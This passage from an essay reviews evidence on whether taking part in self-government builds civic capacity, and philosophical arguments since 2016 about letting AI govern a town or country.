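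The researchers observed what villagers did as well as asking them questions. After the project ended, they offered every village vouchers for building materials, which it could use only if residents raised some money themselves. The GoBifo villages were no better at raising it. The researchers also offered villages a choice of small gifts and watched the meetings at which residents chose. Women played no greater part in these meetings in the GoBifo villages than in the others, although the project had spent years encouraging them to speak.

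These results are unusually trustworthy because the three economists wrote down what they would test before they saw the data. They had hundreds of measures, and they showed that choosing among them afterwards could have made GoBifo appear to have either strengthened or weakened village institutions.

They returned with Maarten Voors eleven years after the project began. The gains in public facilities and trade had lasted, and this time they also found modest improvements in village institutions. So people may have learned slowly, as Mansbridge suspected they would. In a related study, they held a competition for infrastructure grants and found that encouraging villages to hand the job to a technically skilled resident worked better than either leaving it to the chief or having been through GoBifo. For anyone who wants good projects, this result favours relying on expertise.

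A supporter of the educative argument could reply that GoBifo left the chiefs in charge, and villagers who had run a committee for a few years went back to deferring to them. About half of all the villages also managed to raise the money for the vouchers, which suggests that the project was teaching some people to organise when they already knew how. Tocqueville similarly remarked that New Englanders had arrived already educated.

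Mansbridge recalls in *Practice–Thought–Practice* that the philosopher Arnold Kaufman, who coined the term "participatory democracy", soon noticed that people may need practice in participation before they can make it work, a paradox much like Macpherson's vicious circle. GoBifo's facilitators tried to make up for this lack of practice by supporting the villagers temporarily. On most measures, the researchers' first tests found no lasting gain in the villages' capacity to participate.

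### Talking before deciding

GoBifo combined money, meetings and outside help, so its results cannot separate their effects. Grillos (2021), in *Participation Improves Collective Decisions (When It Involves Deliberation)*, separated two parts of participation in a laboratory in Nairobi. She had 570 people work in groups to earn money for a shared fund. Some groups were assigned a task, some chose one by majority vote without talking, and some had to discuss the choice until they agreed.

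The groups that talked made better decisions. Their members were also more likely to change their minds, to agree with the result and to think it fair. Grillos found weaker evidence that discussion changed what people then did. Her laboratory experiment was about decisions made on the day, so it doesn't show whether taking part made anyone a better citizen afterwards. But it suggests that discussion may be the useful part of participation, and many public hearings lead only to a show of hands.

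The longest follow-up of a large discussion comes from America in One Room, a long weekend event held at a Dallas hotel in September 2019. A team led by the political scientist James Fishkin brought together 523 registered voters, who read balanced briefing papers, questioned experts and discussed the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys at home.

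People changed their minds a good deal that weekend, but most changes did not last. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the average participant moved from 4.34 to 3.17 on immigration and was back at 4.01 ten months later. Other effects lasted better. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that after ten months or more, participants were following the election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to. They were also better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress. Shortly before the 2020 election, 91 per cent of participants intended to vote for one of the two main candidates, compared with 86 per cent of the control group.

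The knowledge result is the most interesting because participants knew no more about who controlled Congress at the end of the weekend than at the beginning, so they must have learned it later. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend awakened an interest in politics that kept growing at home, which is very close to what Mill and Pateman would have predicted.

These results may instead reflect who took part. The participants were somewhat more liberal than the control group and better educated from the start. The share who had stopped at high school or earlier was 11 percentage points lower, and educated people may pick up more as an election approaches. Fishkin and colleagues adjust for education and many other differences, and they point out that the two groups started with about the same knowledge on most general questions. But they could adjust only for what they had measured, and people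 who will fly to Dallas to discuss immigration with strangers probably differ from other people in ways that surveys don't measure.

The voting figures are another reason for caution. Participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group favoured him by 4. Some of that gap surely existed before the participants arrived. Otherwise, one weekend with balanced briefing papers, a year before the vote, would have produced a shift that campaigns fail to produce with billions of dollars.

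America in One Room is a partial answer to the worry that people learn nothing from practising politics without power. The participants decided nothing in Dallas, yet they seem to have come away more engaged. But they had a presidential election coming up. Residents of a town that had given its budget to an AI could hold the same kind of weekend, though they would have no budget vote to prepare for afterwards.

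The panel in Turku was smaller and had weaker effects. Its members became more supportive of citizens' panels and slightly more likely to think that politicians respond to ordinary people. Värttö and colleagues found no change in their trust in political institutions or in their confidence in their own ability to take part. The belief that politicians respond rose by 0.12 on a four-point scale in discussion groups that included city councillors, compared with 0.01 in the other groups. Perhaps meeting councillors improved people's opinion of them. Everyone surveyed had taken part in the panel, so these changes cannot be compared with changes among people who did not.

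### Which capacities grew

Turnout is the easiest result to measure because officials record it. But it is not itself a civic capacity, since a person can vote in every election without knowing anything about them. The table therefore lists turnout separately from the five parts of civic capacity.

| | Signs of growth | Signs of no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | San Francisco voters learned about the ballot (Shineman); Dallas participants knew more after ten months (Fishkin and colleagues) | Students paid to vote in Quebec learned no more than others (The Wilson Quarterly) |
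| Judgment | Groups that talked decided better on the day (Grillos) | No test of whether it lasts |
| Public spirit | Very little | No stronger sense of civic duty in San Francisco (Shineman) |
| Political efficacy | Higher in San Francisco after the election, and among Dallas participants after ten months | No more confidence in their own ability in Turku (Värttö and colleagues) |
| Organising skill | Modest gains in village institutions in Sierra Leone after eleven years | GoBifo villages no better at raising money when the project ended |
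| Turnout | Up 4 to 7 points among infrequent voters on criminal juries (Gastil and colleagues) | No change after civil trials, or a year later in San Francisco |

The experiments most strongly support gains in knowledge and efficacy, though this may be partly because researchers have studied what surveys measure most easily. Support is weakest for gains in public spirit, which Mill cared about most. None of these experiments found that anyone had become less selfish. The juror studies had little chance of detecting that change because they relied on voting records, which don't show whom people were thinking of when they voted.

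A useful experiment would be to give some money to former jurors and to people whose trials had collapsed, and let each person donate part of it to a local cause. Economists often run games of this kind. Until someone runs one with jurors, Mill's central claim rests mostly on his own observation of English parish officers.

### What seems to make participation work

Three explanations recur in this research: people learn when they discuss things, when something real depends on the result, and when they take part repeatedly. The evidence for discussion is the strongest. Grillos compared it directly with silent voting. The longer deliberations of deadlocked juries and the apparent effect of unanimity rules on civil jurors also suggest that discussion matters, though the inconclusive result for alternate jurors is a reason for caution.

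The effect of real stakes is harder to assess. Jurors, who decide whether someone goes to prison, changed a little. Villagers in Sierra Leone, who controlled more money than most of them would otherwise have seen in one place, hardly changed at first. In Dallas, people apparently changed even though nothing depended on their discussion. So real stakes do not guarantee that people learn, and people may be able to learn something without them. A proper test would give some groups a binding decision and others an advisory one on the same question, with everything else the same.

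Almost nobody has tested the effect of repeated participation, although Tocqueville and Pateman both thought of participation as a habit that takes years to form. Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes in a polling booth and a weekend in a hotel. Wu and Paluck's factory meetings went on for six weeks. GoBifo went on for years with disappointing results, but it is one project in one country. If serving on a town council for a decade changes people deeply, these experiments would not show it. An experiment that could show it would be very hard to run, because few towns would agree to choose their council by lot for ten years.

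The findings on who gains are more encouraging. The jury effect appeared only among people who had seldom voted before. Fishkin and colleagues likewise report that participants who started with the least political knowledge made the largest lasting gains in engagement. This is what one would expect if participation teaches, since beginners have more to learn.

But beginners are also the people least likely to accept an invitation, as the Turku panel found. Such events reach few people even when organisers work hard at recruitment. The United States had about 168 million registered voters in 2020. Giving one per cent of them a weekend like the one in Dallas, at 523 people a time, would take more than 3,200 weekends, or about 62 years of weekly events. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, notes that only a handful of efforts to build more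 deliberation into politics have had a lasting impact.

Juries do better in this respect because service is compulsory, so they reach people who would have ignored an invitation. A government that wants participation to educate citizens might therefore achieve more by requiring them to serve in small groups that deliberate and make decisions than by holding more public hearings for volunteers. It is unclear whether the benefits would justify the compulsion, since the best estimate is that a person who serves on a criminal jury votes in one extra election out of every 25.

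## What happens to citizens who lose self-government

Juries and discussion weekends add a little participation to people's lives, while Mill's good despot would remove nearly all participation. The small gains found in those experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large the loss would be. Similarly, someone who gets hardly any fitter from one extra swim a month can still become very unfit by giving up exercise.

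Researchers cannot abolish the councils of randomly chosen towns, so the evidence comes from governments that weakened or removed self-government for their own reasons, and from people who later regained it.

### Denmark's larger municipalities

Denmark's 2007 local government reform merged 239 municipalities and left 32 untouched, according to Blom-Hansen, Serritzlew and Houlberg in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Effectiveness*. The number of local councillors fell from about 4,600 to about 2,500. Nobody lost the vote, but a resident whose municipality grew from 10,000 people to 50,000 had a much smaller share in its decisions and was less likely to know a councillor.

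In *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, Lassen and Serritzlew (2011) used surveys from before and after the reform to compare internal political efficacy, people's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it, in merged and unmerged municipalities. If the average score fell by five points where municipalities merged and by two points elsewhere, they would attribute the three-point difference to the merger. They found that larger municipalities reduced internal efficacy by an amount they call sizeable, within four years of the reform at most. The central government imposed the changes, so the result can't simply reflect confident people choosing to live in small places.

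People can lose confidence without losing ability. Someone who could follow a small municipality's accounts may be right to doubt that he could follow those of one five times the size. The loss of confidence may also be temporary, since some effects of a merger may come from the upheaval of the reform rather than from size, as Kjær and Houlberg point out. A Danish thesis, *The Effects of Sub-National Government Consolidations*, suggests that people's confidence in local politicians and attachment to their community suffered because the administration moved farther away, not because the population grew. If so, an AI that answered residents' questions at any hour might avoid part of the damage, even though it left them less to decide.

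### School boards under state control

American states sometimes take over a local school district that is short of money or has poor results, and the elected board loses its powers. In *Takeover* (2018), the political scientist Domingo Morel argued that this particularly harms Black communities, whose politicians have often started out on school boards. He describes harm mostly to organisation. Residents still know how to campaign, but they lose an office worth campaigning for and the groups that form around it. Morel also studied Central Falls, a small city in Rhode Island where Latinos had little representation before the state took over the schools in 1991. The takeover helped them gain a foothold in local politics. People who had little share in self-government may lose less when a state suspends it.

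New Jersey ran the schools in Newark from 1995 to 2018. Residents kept electing a board, but it could only advise, and the state's superintendent could overrule it. Residents still cared how the schools were run, though Mill would have expected them to lose interest. When the superintendent reorganised the schools in the mid-2010s, parents packed the meetings and students occupied her office. The city also elected Ras Baraka, a high-school principal who had campaigned against state control, as mayor.

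Residents of Flint, Michigan, also kept a good deal of civic capacity after they lost control of their city. Emergency managers appointed by the state ran it from 2011 to 2015, and in 2014 the city switched its water supply to the Flint River. When the water came out brown, residents organised protests and worked with researchers from Virginia Tech to test samples from more than 250 homes for lead. The city went back to its old supply in October 2015. Mill wanted an alert public to provide this kind of safeguard, although in Flint it took about eighteen months to work.

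In these cases the rulers failed, or many residents thought they had. Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg studied 35 school takeovers in a 2022 paper and found no average improvement in test scores. Anger can keep people organised for a long time, but an AI that balances the budget every year gives nobody a reason to occupy an office in protest.

### Decades of communism

Communist rule lasted much longer. Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2013), in *Associated with the Past*, compared civic life in 24 formerly communist countries with that in 42 other countries. Their main analysis uses surveys from 1990 to 2002 that asked people whether they belonged to organisations such as sports clubs, arts groups and professional associations. They left out trade unions because communist states had made membership compulsory for most workers in state firms.

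Their estimates imply that people in formerly communist countries belonged to about 59 per cent fewer types of organisation than people elsewhere. Much of this gap had other causes. These countries were less religious, for instance, and churchgoers tend to join more organisations. After allowing for such differences and for the economic crisis of the 1990s, the gap was about 35 per cent. Without those adjustments, the gap between East and West Germans, who share a language and much of their history, was about 27 per cent.

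Pop-Eleches and Tucker also compared people who had spent different numbers of years under communism. Each additional year went with about 2 per cent fewer memberships, allowing for age and for conditions in the country. At that rate forty years would cut membership by more than half. Years between the ages of 6 and 17 mattered most, and the effect of adult years was too small to distinguish from zero. (Political beliefs seem to work differently. In their later book, *Communism's Shadow*, they found that adult years did more to make people share communist views.)

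The kind of regime also mattered. Years under Stalinism, the most violent period, had almost no measurable effect. The largest effect, about 3.3 per cent a year, came from the later regimes that Pop-Eleches and Tucker call post-totalitarian, which were less repressive and had rulers less committed to the ideology. Reformist communist governments had a smaller effect, about 1.5 per cent a year, so gentler rule did not always do more damage. The results therefore seem to only partly support Mill's suspicion that Augustus's mild rule prepared the Romans for Tiberius. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that Stalinism's campaigns to get everyone involved left a habit that partly offset the harm.

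### Lost skill, or lost appetite

Communist states deprived citizens of practice in self-government, and they also outlawed or marginalised independent associations and gave people good reasons to distrust anything public. Someone who joined no association in 1995 may have lacked the skill, the trust, the legal right or a club to join.

Legal restrictions are unlikely to explain most of the gap. By the end of the 1990s, many of these countries had been holding free elections for a decade, yet the gap was as wide as at the start. Controlling for political freedom hardly changed the gap. A shortage of clubs probably matters more, but it cannot easily explain why people in the same country differ according to how many years they lived under communism. They have the same clubs to choose from, so the difference must come from their past.

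Distrust appears to explain little of the gap in joining organisations. Under communism, people relied on small circles of friends to get scarce goods, and they might have continued to do so afterwards. Pop-Eleches and Tucker identified respondents who valued friends highly but thought one can't be too careful with people in general. These respondents joined slightly less, but they accounted for almost none of the gap. However, two survey questions are a crude measure and may miss a more specific distrust of organisations.

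Nobody measured skill, so the figures could reflect either people who never learned how to take part or people who know how but don't want to. One of the two researchers remembers that pupils at his school in Romania in the 1980s were repeatedly told that everybody had to turn up on Sunday for "voluntary work". A woman with that childhood might know how to run a meeting and never want to attend another. Training would help only people who never learned.

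An AI-run town would not interfere with clubs or punish people for complaining. It would therefore avoid many of the things that may have kept Romanians and Russians from taking part in civic life, and its residents would probably lose less than the figures on communist rule suggest.

### People who took power back

Some people have rebelled successfully after decades without self-government. Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union, began in the summer of 1980, after 35 years of communist rule, and had close to ten million members within about a year. Pop-Eleches and Tucker classify most of the preceding two decades in Poland as post-totalitarian, the kind of rule they found most demobilising. Portugal built a stable democracy after nearly half a century of dictatorship, and Spain did so after almost forty years under Franco.

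South Korea is an even harder case for Mill, because its autocrats delivered rapid growth. Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961, and he and another general ruled for most of the next 26 years. In June 1987 mass protests forced the regime to accept a direct presidential election. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, crowds gathered outside the National Assembly and legislators voted the decree down within hours.

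These cases rule out the claim that people who do not govern themselves necessarily lose the ability to do so, but not Mill's more modest claim that such people resist less well than they otherwise would have. The cases are also all successes, and many more peoples might have rebelled but never did. Solidarity had help from the Catholic Church, which the communists had never managed to control, and Korean protesters could draw on churches and universities. People seem able to learn self-government outside government, as long as their ruler leaves them somewhere to do it.

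Hong Kong in the last decades of British rule is perhaps the closest historical approximation to rule by Mill's good despot. London appointed the governor, and the Legislative Council had no elected members until 1985. From the mid-1970s the territory had an effective anti-corruption agency, low taxes, independent courts, a lively press and fast-rising incomes. Hundreds of thousands of residents still marched in 1989, in 2003 and again in 2019, which is evidence against the claim that good administration makes people passive. Mill could reply that he had predicted this, since he thought that a despot who permits education and free discussion will create a demand for self-rule. If so, his chapter gives less reason to fear a good despot who permits both. The marchers eventually lost to a much stronger government in Beijing, and perhaps no amount of civic capacity would have been enough to resist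 it.

### Italian towns, seven centuries later

If losing self-government damages people slowly, having had it might protect them for a long time. In the Middle Ages, dozens of towns in northern and central Italy threw off the Holy Roman Emperor's control and governed themselves. In *Long-Term Persistence*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2016) studied more than 5,000 towns and found that those that had once governed themselves still had about two more nonprofit organisations per thousand people than the others, when the average was 6.4. Their pupils also cheated less in a national mathematics test and were more inclined to credit success to their own effort.

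Prosperous towns may have been better both at winning freedom and at sustaining civic life. To account for this possibility, Guiso and colleagues looked at towns that had a bishop before the year 1000. A bishop could threaten to excommunicate anyone who broke the townspeople's pact of mutual help, which made independence easier. In the north, towns with an early bishop have more civic life today by all three of the study's measures. In the south, where Norman kings prevented towns from becoming free, such towns have more civic life by only one measure.

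Sevilla (2023), in *Persistence*, re-analysed the data from this test and could not reproduce the results for nonprofits or cheating. Neighbouring towns resemble each other in many ways, so a chance pattern on a map can look like an effect of history. He also found no sign that medieval freedom had caused the pupils' greater belief in their own effort, which was the proposed explanation for how the effect lasted.

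One result did hold up. After the Second World War, Italy gave gold medals to towns whose people had shown heroism in resisting the Fascists and Nazis in 1943–1945, and the formerly free towns were about 24 percentage points more likely to have one. This is the outcome closest to Mill's worry, since it concerns standing up to a bad ruler. However, only twenty towns in the sample won the medal, and excluding the provincial capitals lowers the estimate to 16 points and makes it less certain. The result is also weak evidence about civic skill, because medieval assemblies could not have taught anyone alive in 1943.

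Some free towns later gave one lord power for life, and these lords frequently kept the towns' institutions. The other free towns more often fell to a neighbour that abolished theirs. The towns that gave power to a lord have more nonprofits today than the others. Sevilla's doubts about the nonprofit figures apply here too, but the comparison suggests that the institutions that survive under a ruler may matter as much as who the ruler is.

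### Whether good results win people over

Residents of an AI-run town might come to prefer being governed well, even if AI rule doesn't make them passive. *On the endogeneity of political preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) used 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries to study how experience of democracy affects support for it. It found that living under democracy for about 8.5 more years raised support by as much as having secondary instead of only primary education.

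In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, a larger and more detailed study, Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2024) found that this effect came almost entirely from democracies that performed well. They compared age groups within countries, using surveys of about 560,000 people. Ten more years of democracy raised support by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation, a little over a quarter of the difference in support between Hong Kong and mainland China. Years in a democracy with slow growth or high corruption had no clear effect. Autocracies that performed well won no more support than those that performed badly.

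This only partly fits Mill's view that people become attached to what they take part in. If participation were enough, people should also grow fonder of badly run democracies, where they vote just as often. Good administration doesn't seem to be enough either, since successful autocrats apparently don't win people over. One survey question, especially relevant to rule by AI, asked whether it would be good to let experts, rather than the government, decide what they think is best for the country. People who had lived longer under economically successful democracy were more opposed.

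Researchers disagree about whether people get used to autocracy. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time* quotes Fuchs-Schündeln as saying that the longer people live in any political system, the more they come to accept it. The disagreement may partly be about interpretation. Suppose one fifty-year-old has lived through thirty years of democracy and twenty of dictatorship, and another has lived through the reverse. If the first supports democracy more, she may have come to favor it by living under it, or the second may have come to accept dictatorship in the same way. Among people of the same age, more years under one system always mean fewer under the other, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

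Support for democracy is an attitude that a person can hold without being able to read a budget. Acemoglu and colleagues do find that democracies with more public support had fewer coups and that their economies coped better with shocks, though they call this evidence suggestive.

The standards for counting these autocracies as successful were also modest. A country passed the test for growth if it avoided a particularly bad year, which a dictatorship can do while jailing its critics. Denmark's government is honest and capable, but its citizens kept their votes. Only late colonial Hong Kong comes close to combining good government with citizens who have no say in it, and one city with an unusual history cannot settle the question. It is also unclear whether the other cases overstate or understate the harm to civic life under a good ruler. Fear and shortages may have kept people out of public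 life under communism, in which case a kinder ruler would do less harm. But bad rulers also give people something to organise against, so a kinder one could do more.

### How fast capacity falls and returns

Confidence seems to fall quickly, since the Danish surveys showed a change within four years, while the habit of joining groups fades more slowly. At the average rate in the communist data, 2 per cent a year, the invented town would lose about a tenth of its club memberships in five years. The loss could be faster among its schoolchildren, because the highest rate in the data, for years lived under post-totalitarian rule between the ages of 6 and 17, is about 5.6 per cent a year, or a quarter over five years. Both figures are probably too high for a town that has handed over only its budget, and they leave out any deskilling from relying on AI.

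The ability to organise can apparently come back within months if people have a grievance and some independent institutions, as in Poland in 1980. Everyday participation takes much longer. It had not recovered in the formerly communist countries after a decade, and Pop-Eleches and Tucker expect it to recover mainly as new generations replace old ones. That would take decades, since a Pole who was seventeen in 1989 will not turn 65 until 2037. Pop-Eleches and Tucker add that older people may pass their reluctance to participate on to their children, which would slow recovery further.

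None of these studies measured how long people remember how to do a particular public job, such as setting a budget. This may depend mostly on whether the people who once did the job are still around. Five years after the handover, the town's seven former councillors could probably still set a budget. After thirty years, a councillor who was 50 at the handover would be 80, and hardly anyone of working age would have done it.

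## The debate over rule by algorithm since 2016

Few of the rulers in those cases governed better than the people could have governed themselves, but an AI might. Since 2016 philosophers have argued about whether people should let AI govern them. Few discuss the education of citizens at length, but most of their arguments depend on some view of what people lose when they stop governing.

### Systems that nobody can follow

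Danaher's 2016 article was mainly about legitimacy, a government's right to rule. He adapted an argument by the philosopher David Estlund, who had pointed out that people who judge governments purely by their results seem bound to give power to whoever knows best. Danaher replaced Estlund's experts with algorithms. He held that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in and understand it, and that relying on algorithms makes both harder. Like the claim to an equal say, this argument doesn't depend on anyone learning from taking part.

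One of his illustrations does concern learning, though. Amazon used software in some warehouses that put each new item on whatever shelf had room, so a novel might sit beside a kettle. This was more efficient than grouping similar goods together, but workers needed the software to find anything. Because there was no layout to learn, a worker with ten years' experience would be as lost as a newcomer if the software failed. Officials who ran a government with such software might be in the same position, however long they had served.

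Danaher did not think people should simply resist rule by algorithm. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and they might be less biased than officials. He looked for ways to keep people involved and found problems with all of them. A right to have a person review the algorithm's decisions would mostly give power to the few experts able to review them. Drugs or implants might one day make ordinary citizens as capable as those experts, but even the cleverest human cannot follow a calculation with billions of parts. Giving each citizen an AI assistant seemed more practical. But he noted that in chess, where people and computers then played in teams, the best players were not the most successful human partners because they tended to second-guess the computer too often.

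Danaher thinks people must be able to examine the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it picks them out. Few people could do that for the tax office they have now, but he replies that this is no reason to accept more decisions they can't examine. An AI that explained its decisions well might meet his standard and still not satisfy Mill, because reading a clear explanation of a budget takes much less thought than drawing up the budget.

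### Passive recipients

Three years later, Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, came much closer to the educative argument. He distinguished moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who can suffer or benefit but do not take charge of their own lives. Adults are both, but Danaher feared that AI would leave them little to do as agents, and he compared agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. One of his illustrations was the film *WALL-E*, in which kindly robots, much like Tocqueville's guardian, look after passengers who ride around a spaceship in motorised chairs.

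Danaher's political example is an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm has flagged the claim as possible fraud. If the official doesn't understand the reason for the flag and can't challenge it, he says, she is little more than a "rubber stamp". The law still gives her the decision, but she no longer gets the practice of making it. She holds public office without weighing anyone's interests, which is the part of the job that Mill thought educated people.

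Danaher admitted that people who lose one outlet for their agency may find another. Someone who no longer has to drive, for example, has more time to coach a football team. His argument predicts a crisis only if AI takes over most of these outlets at once. He argued that it would, by replacing workers, making government decisions and running people's private lives through digital assistants. His argument is therefore a weak objection to a town handing only its budget over to AI. It is a stronger objection if the residents have also lost their jobs, since the workplace was where Cole and Pateman hoped people would learn to govern.

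Chan replied in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher had shown only that people would feel tempted to rely too much on AI, not that most would give in. Chan cited Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to live their own lives and really have the qualities they admire. They might refuse to let an AI assistant run their lives for the same reason.

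Nozick's machine involves one enormous decision, but people usually come to rely on software through small ones. Someone who would never plug in for life may let an assistant plan a journey, then answer a landlord, then choose a school. Chan acknowledges that people may intend to resist and still fail, but puts the burden of proof on Danaher. That seems fair for private life but is less fair for government, where a resident who dislikes relying on AI can't opt out alone. Once the council has voted to hand the budget over to AI, she loses her chance to argue about it, however independent-minded she is.

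### The decision box

The fullest early defence of AI rule was a thought experiment. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin, which produces policies when people give it their goals and constraints. After rigorous tests, they find that it does much better than human experts and has made no major errors so far, but they can't work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether they should use it.

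He argues that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values and adopt the ones that serve those values best. If an AI is better than people at finding such policies in some areas, society should use it there. He calls the defence shallow partly because he sets aside problems such as bias and the loss of privacy, and he says the whole paper is void if AI never becomes good enough.

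Sætra then considers the objection that people need politics to flourish. He replies that Aristotle, the usual authority for this view, can also be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's. He also asks how much would change, since few people take an active part in politics now and bureaucrats already make many decisions. The challenge is reasonable, because only a few dozen people in the invented town did much governing.

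Sætra answers the educative argument briefly. He grants that people learn from taking part, and that this benefit could in principle outweigh the harm of worse policies. But he thinks nobody has to choose between participation and good policy, because people could help design the algorithm. His example is WeBuildAI, a method that a food-donation service used to decide how to distribute its deliveries. He reports that the service became more efficient, that people thought the results fairer, and that the method could make people more aware of how algorithms work. He concludes that if a system can offer both participation and efficiency, there is "little reason to choose sub-optimality".

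None of those results measures civic capacity. Someone who understands how a delivery algorithm works may be no better at judging a tax proposal and no more willing to consider the neighbours. Still, designing such a system could plausibly teach something. A volunteer driver who has to decide how far is reasonable to drive to reach a poorer district weighs her own convenience against a stranger's need for food, which is the kind of exercise Mill hoped parish office would provide.

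The larger difficulty is that people design a system much less often than they use it. If 200 residents help design the town's budgeting AI and the town redesigns it every ten years, residents get 200 rounds of practice in a decade. The old council and its regulars, about fifty people a year, got 500. The town could match that by redesigning the system every four years, but then residents would be making many more of the choices, and the town might lose some of the advantage of leaving them to the AI. Sætra's answer may be right for some systems, but a single delivery service isn't enough evidence that participation and efficiency go together in general.

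### Letting people set the goals

Sætra wants citizens to choose society's goals and an AI to choose the policies that reach them. He thinks this might revive democracy, because politics would be easier to follow if it were only about basic values, and everyone would be equally free to join in. Citizens would also be equally excluded from making policy, which he sees as an advantage because no group of experts would rule the others.

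The division has some merit as a way of educating people. Residents can't copy a choice between values from the AI. If the AI's policies were the best available, residents would also learn more from their mistakes. When a human council closes the swimming pool, nobody can be sure whether the town chose the wrong priorities or the councillors managed the money badly. With Sætra's box, residents who had voted for low taxes would know that the pool had closed because of their own choice.

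But people often discover what they value only when they have to choose between things they want. Suppose the town adopts safe roads, low taxes and a good library as its goals. Hardly anyone objects, because almost everyone wants all three. Residents used to argue about whether to spend $40,000 on opening the library on Saturdays or put it towards a bridge. Now the AI decides, so they vote on their values without having to find out how much they care about the library.

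The AI could show them by publishing three budgets, one of which keeps the Saturdays and delays the bridge, and asking the town to choose. A public argument about those budgets would probably teach residents a good deal, but they would then be setting policy. Sætra follows the philosopher Arne Næss in holding that technical questions are also political, which makes it hard to say where goals end and policy begins. The more goal-setting educates people, the more it seems to involve them in the policy decisions that Sætra's division of labour leaves to the AI.

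Residents who have never drafted a budget can judge three that are put in front of them, but they may not notice that a better fourth option is missing. Votes on fundamental values would be rare, and Tocqueville thought people learn more from small daily decisions than from great ones every few years. A town that takes the educative argument seriously would do better to leave some decisions entirely to residents, from the first draft to the complaints afterwards, than to give them only the opening stage of every decision.

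### Sending a machine to vote

By 2024 researchers could study real systems instead of hypothetical ones, because large language models could summarise thousands of comments, write compromise statements, lead discussions and predict how someone would vote. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) reviewed experiments of all four kinds and asked whether these uses served the values that make democracy worth having. One of those values is the opportunity to exercise civic virtue by taking part in politics, which they regard as good in itself and part of a good life.

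Lazar and Manuali object most strongly on educative grounds to AI agents that vote in a person's place. Such an agent might represent its owner more faithfully than a politician does, with almost no effort on the owner's part, but they write that "one cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent." The agent also works from its owner's existing views. A woman who opposes a hostel on her street might change her mind after meeting the people who need it, but an agent voting from last year's questionnaire would still oppose it. Asking her again every month would keep her answers current, but it would not bring her into contact with those people.

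Whether this is a loss depends on what she would otherwise have done. Lazar and Manuali remark that voters' reluctance to spend time on deliberation is a bigger obstacle than any shortage of people to chair it. If she would have stayed at home, the agent has replaced nothing, and its questions may make her think about the hostel for the first time. The agent harms people who would have gone to the meeting and now feel that they needn't. In a town of 15,000 adults where fifty attend hearings, giving everyone a free agent could make politics more representative, but the town could also lose most of its practised citizens.

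Lazar and Manuali also want to keep language models out of the procedures that settle disputes. In one experiment they describe, a model wrote statements to represent participants' opinions on abortion policy, and 84 per cent of participants said theirs captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali doubt that people would be so easily satisfied if the statement were going to become law. Someone who loses a majority vote can count the hands and see why she lost, but if a model decides, she can't inspect the reasoning, and running it again might give a different answer. Elections teach people to accept defeat and try again, and it is hard to see how they would learn that from a verdict they can't check.

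They are much more hopeful about what they call the informal public sphere, the unofficial talk and news through which people form opinions. A model could translate a planning notice for someone new to the country, or pick out the few original ideas among 10,000 comments. Some of their doubts about whether models could do this reliably concern the technology of 2024, but their argument about delegation doesn't depend on how good the technology is. It implies a fairly practical test of whether the software helps a resident take part or takes part for her. A summary of the budget could do either, since it might let a busy nurse speak at a hearing or lead her to think she has already done enough.

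### A people's moral record

An individual can develop good character in a hospital or a family, but Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that AI rule takes something from a people as a whole. He first argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. This is plausible for the common objection that rule by the educated would favour the social groups that educated people come from. An AI does not belong to any of these groups, although the people who built it do. Donahue argues that another objection still applies, because no form of epistocracy gives a people an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

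In 1833 Britain's Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, after campaigners had collected more than a million signatures. If an AI had ruled Britain and ended slavery by decree, the enslaved people would have been just as free, but the British could not have counted abolition as something they had done.

Unlike the educative argument, the objection doesn't depend on evidence that campaigning makes people better, so the disappointing experiments on public spirit don't affect it. Clubs and workplaces can't easily replace what is lost either, because a choir's achievements, for example, don't belong to the nation. Donahue presents the objection as a new reason to value democracy, and it would hold however good AI became at finding the right decisions.

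But a people that can achieve something can also fail, and the failure can harm others. If an AI could have ended slavery in 1800, waiting until 1833 so that the British could do it themselves would have been monstrous. The opportunity for moral achievement therefore can't outweigh every gain from better decisions. Donahue's argument seems strongest where delay harms few people, or where the people it harms are also the ones who get credit for the achievement. The argument also gives a small town little reason to keep control of its budget, since setting a sensible property tax is not much of a moral achievement. A country that accepted it might let an AI set its taxes but continue to make its own decisions about prisons and refugees.

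### Handing over the largest decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, far beyond those of a single town or country. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under that pen name as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks AIs could become wiser, kinder and much faster than any human government. He also wants them to keep reconsidering their values, because he expects future generations to find our morality as mistaken as we find that of slave-owning societies.

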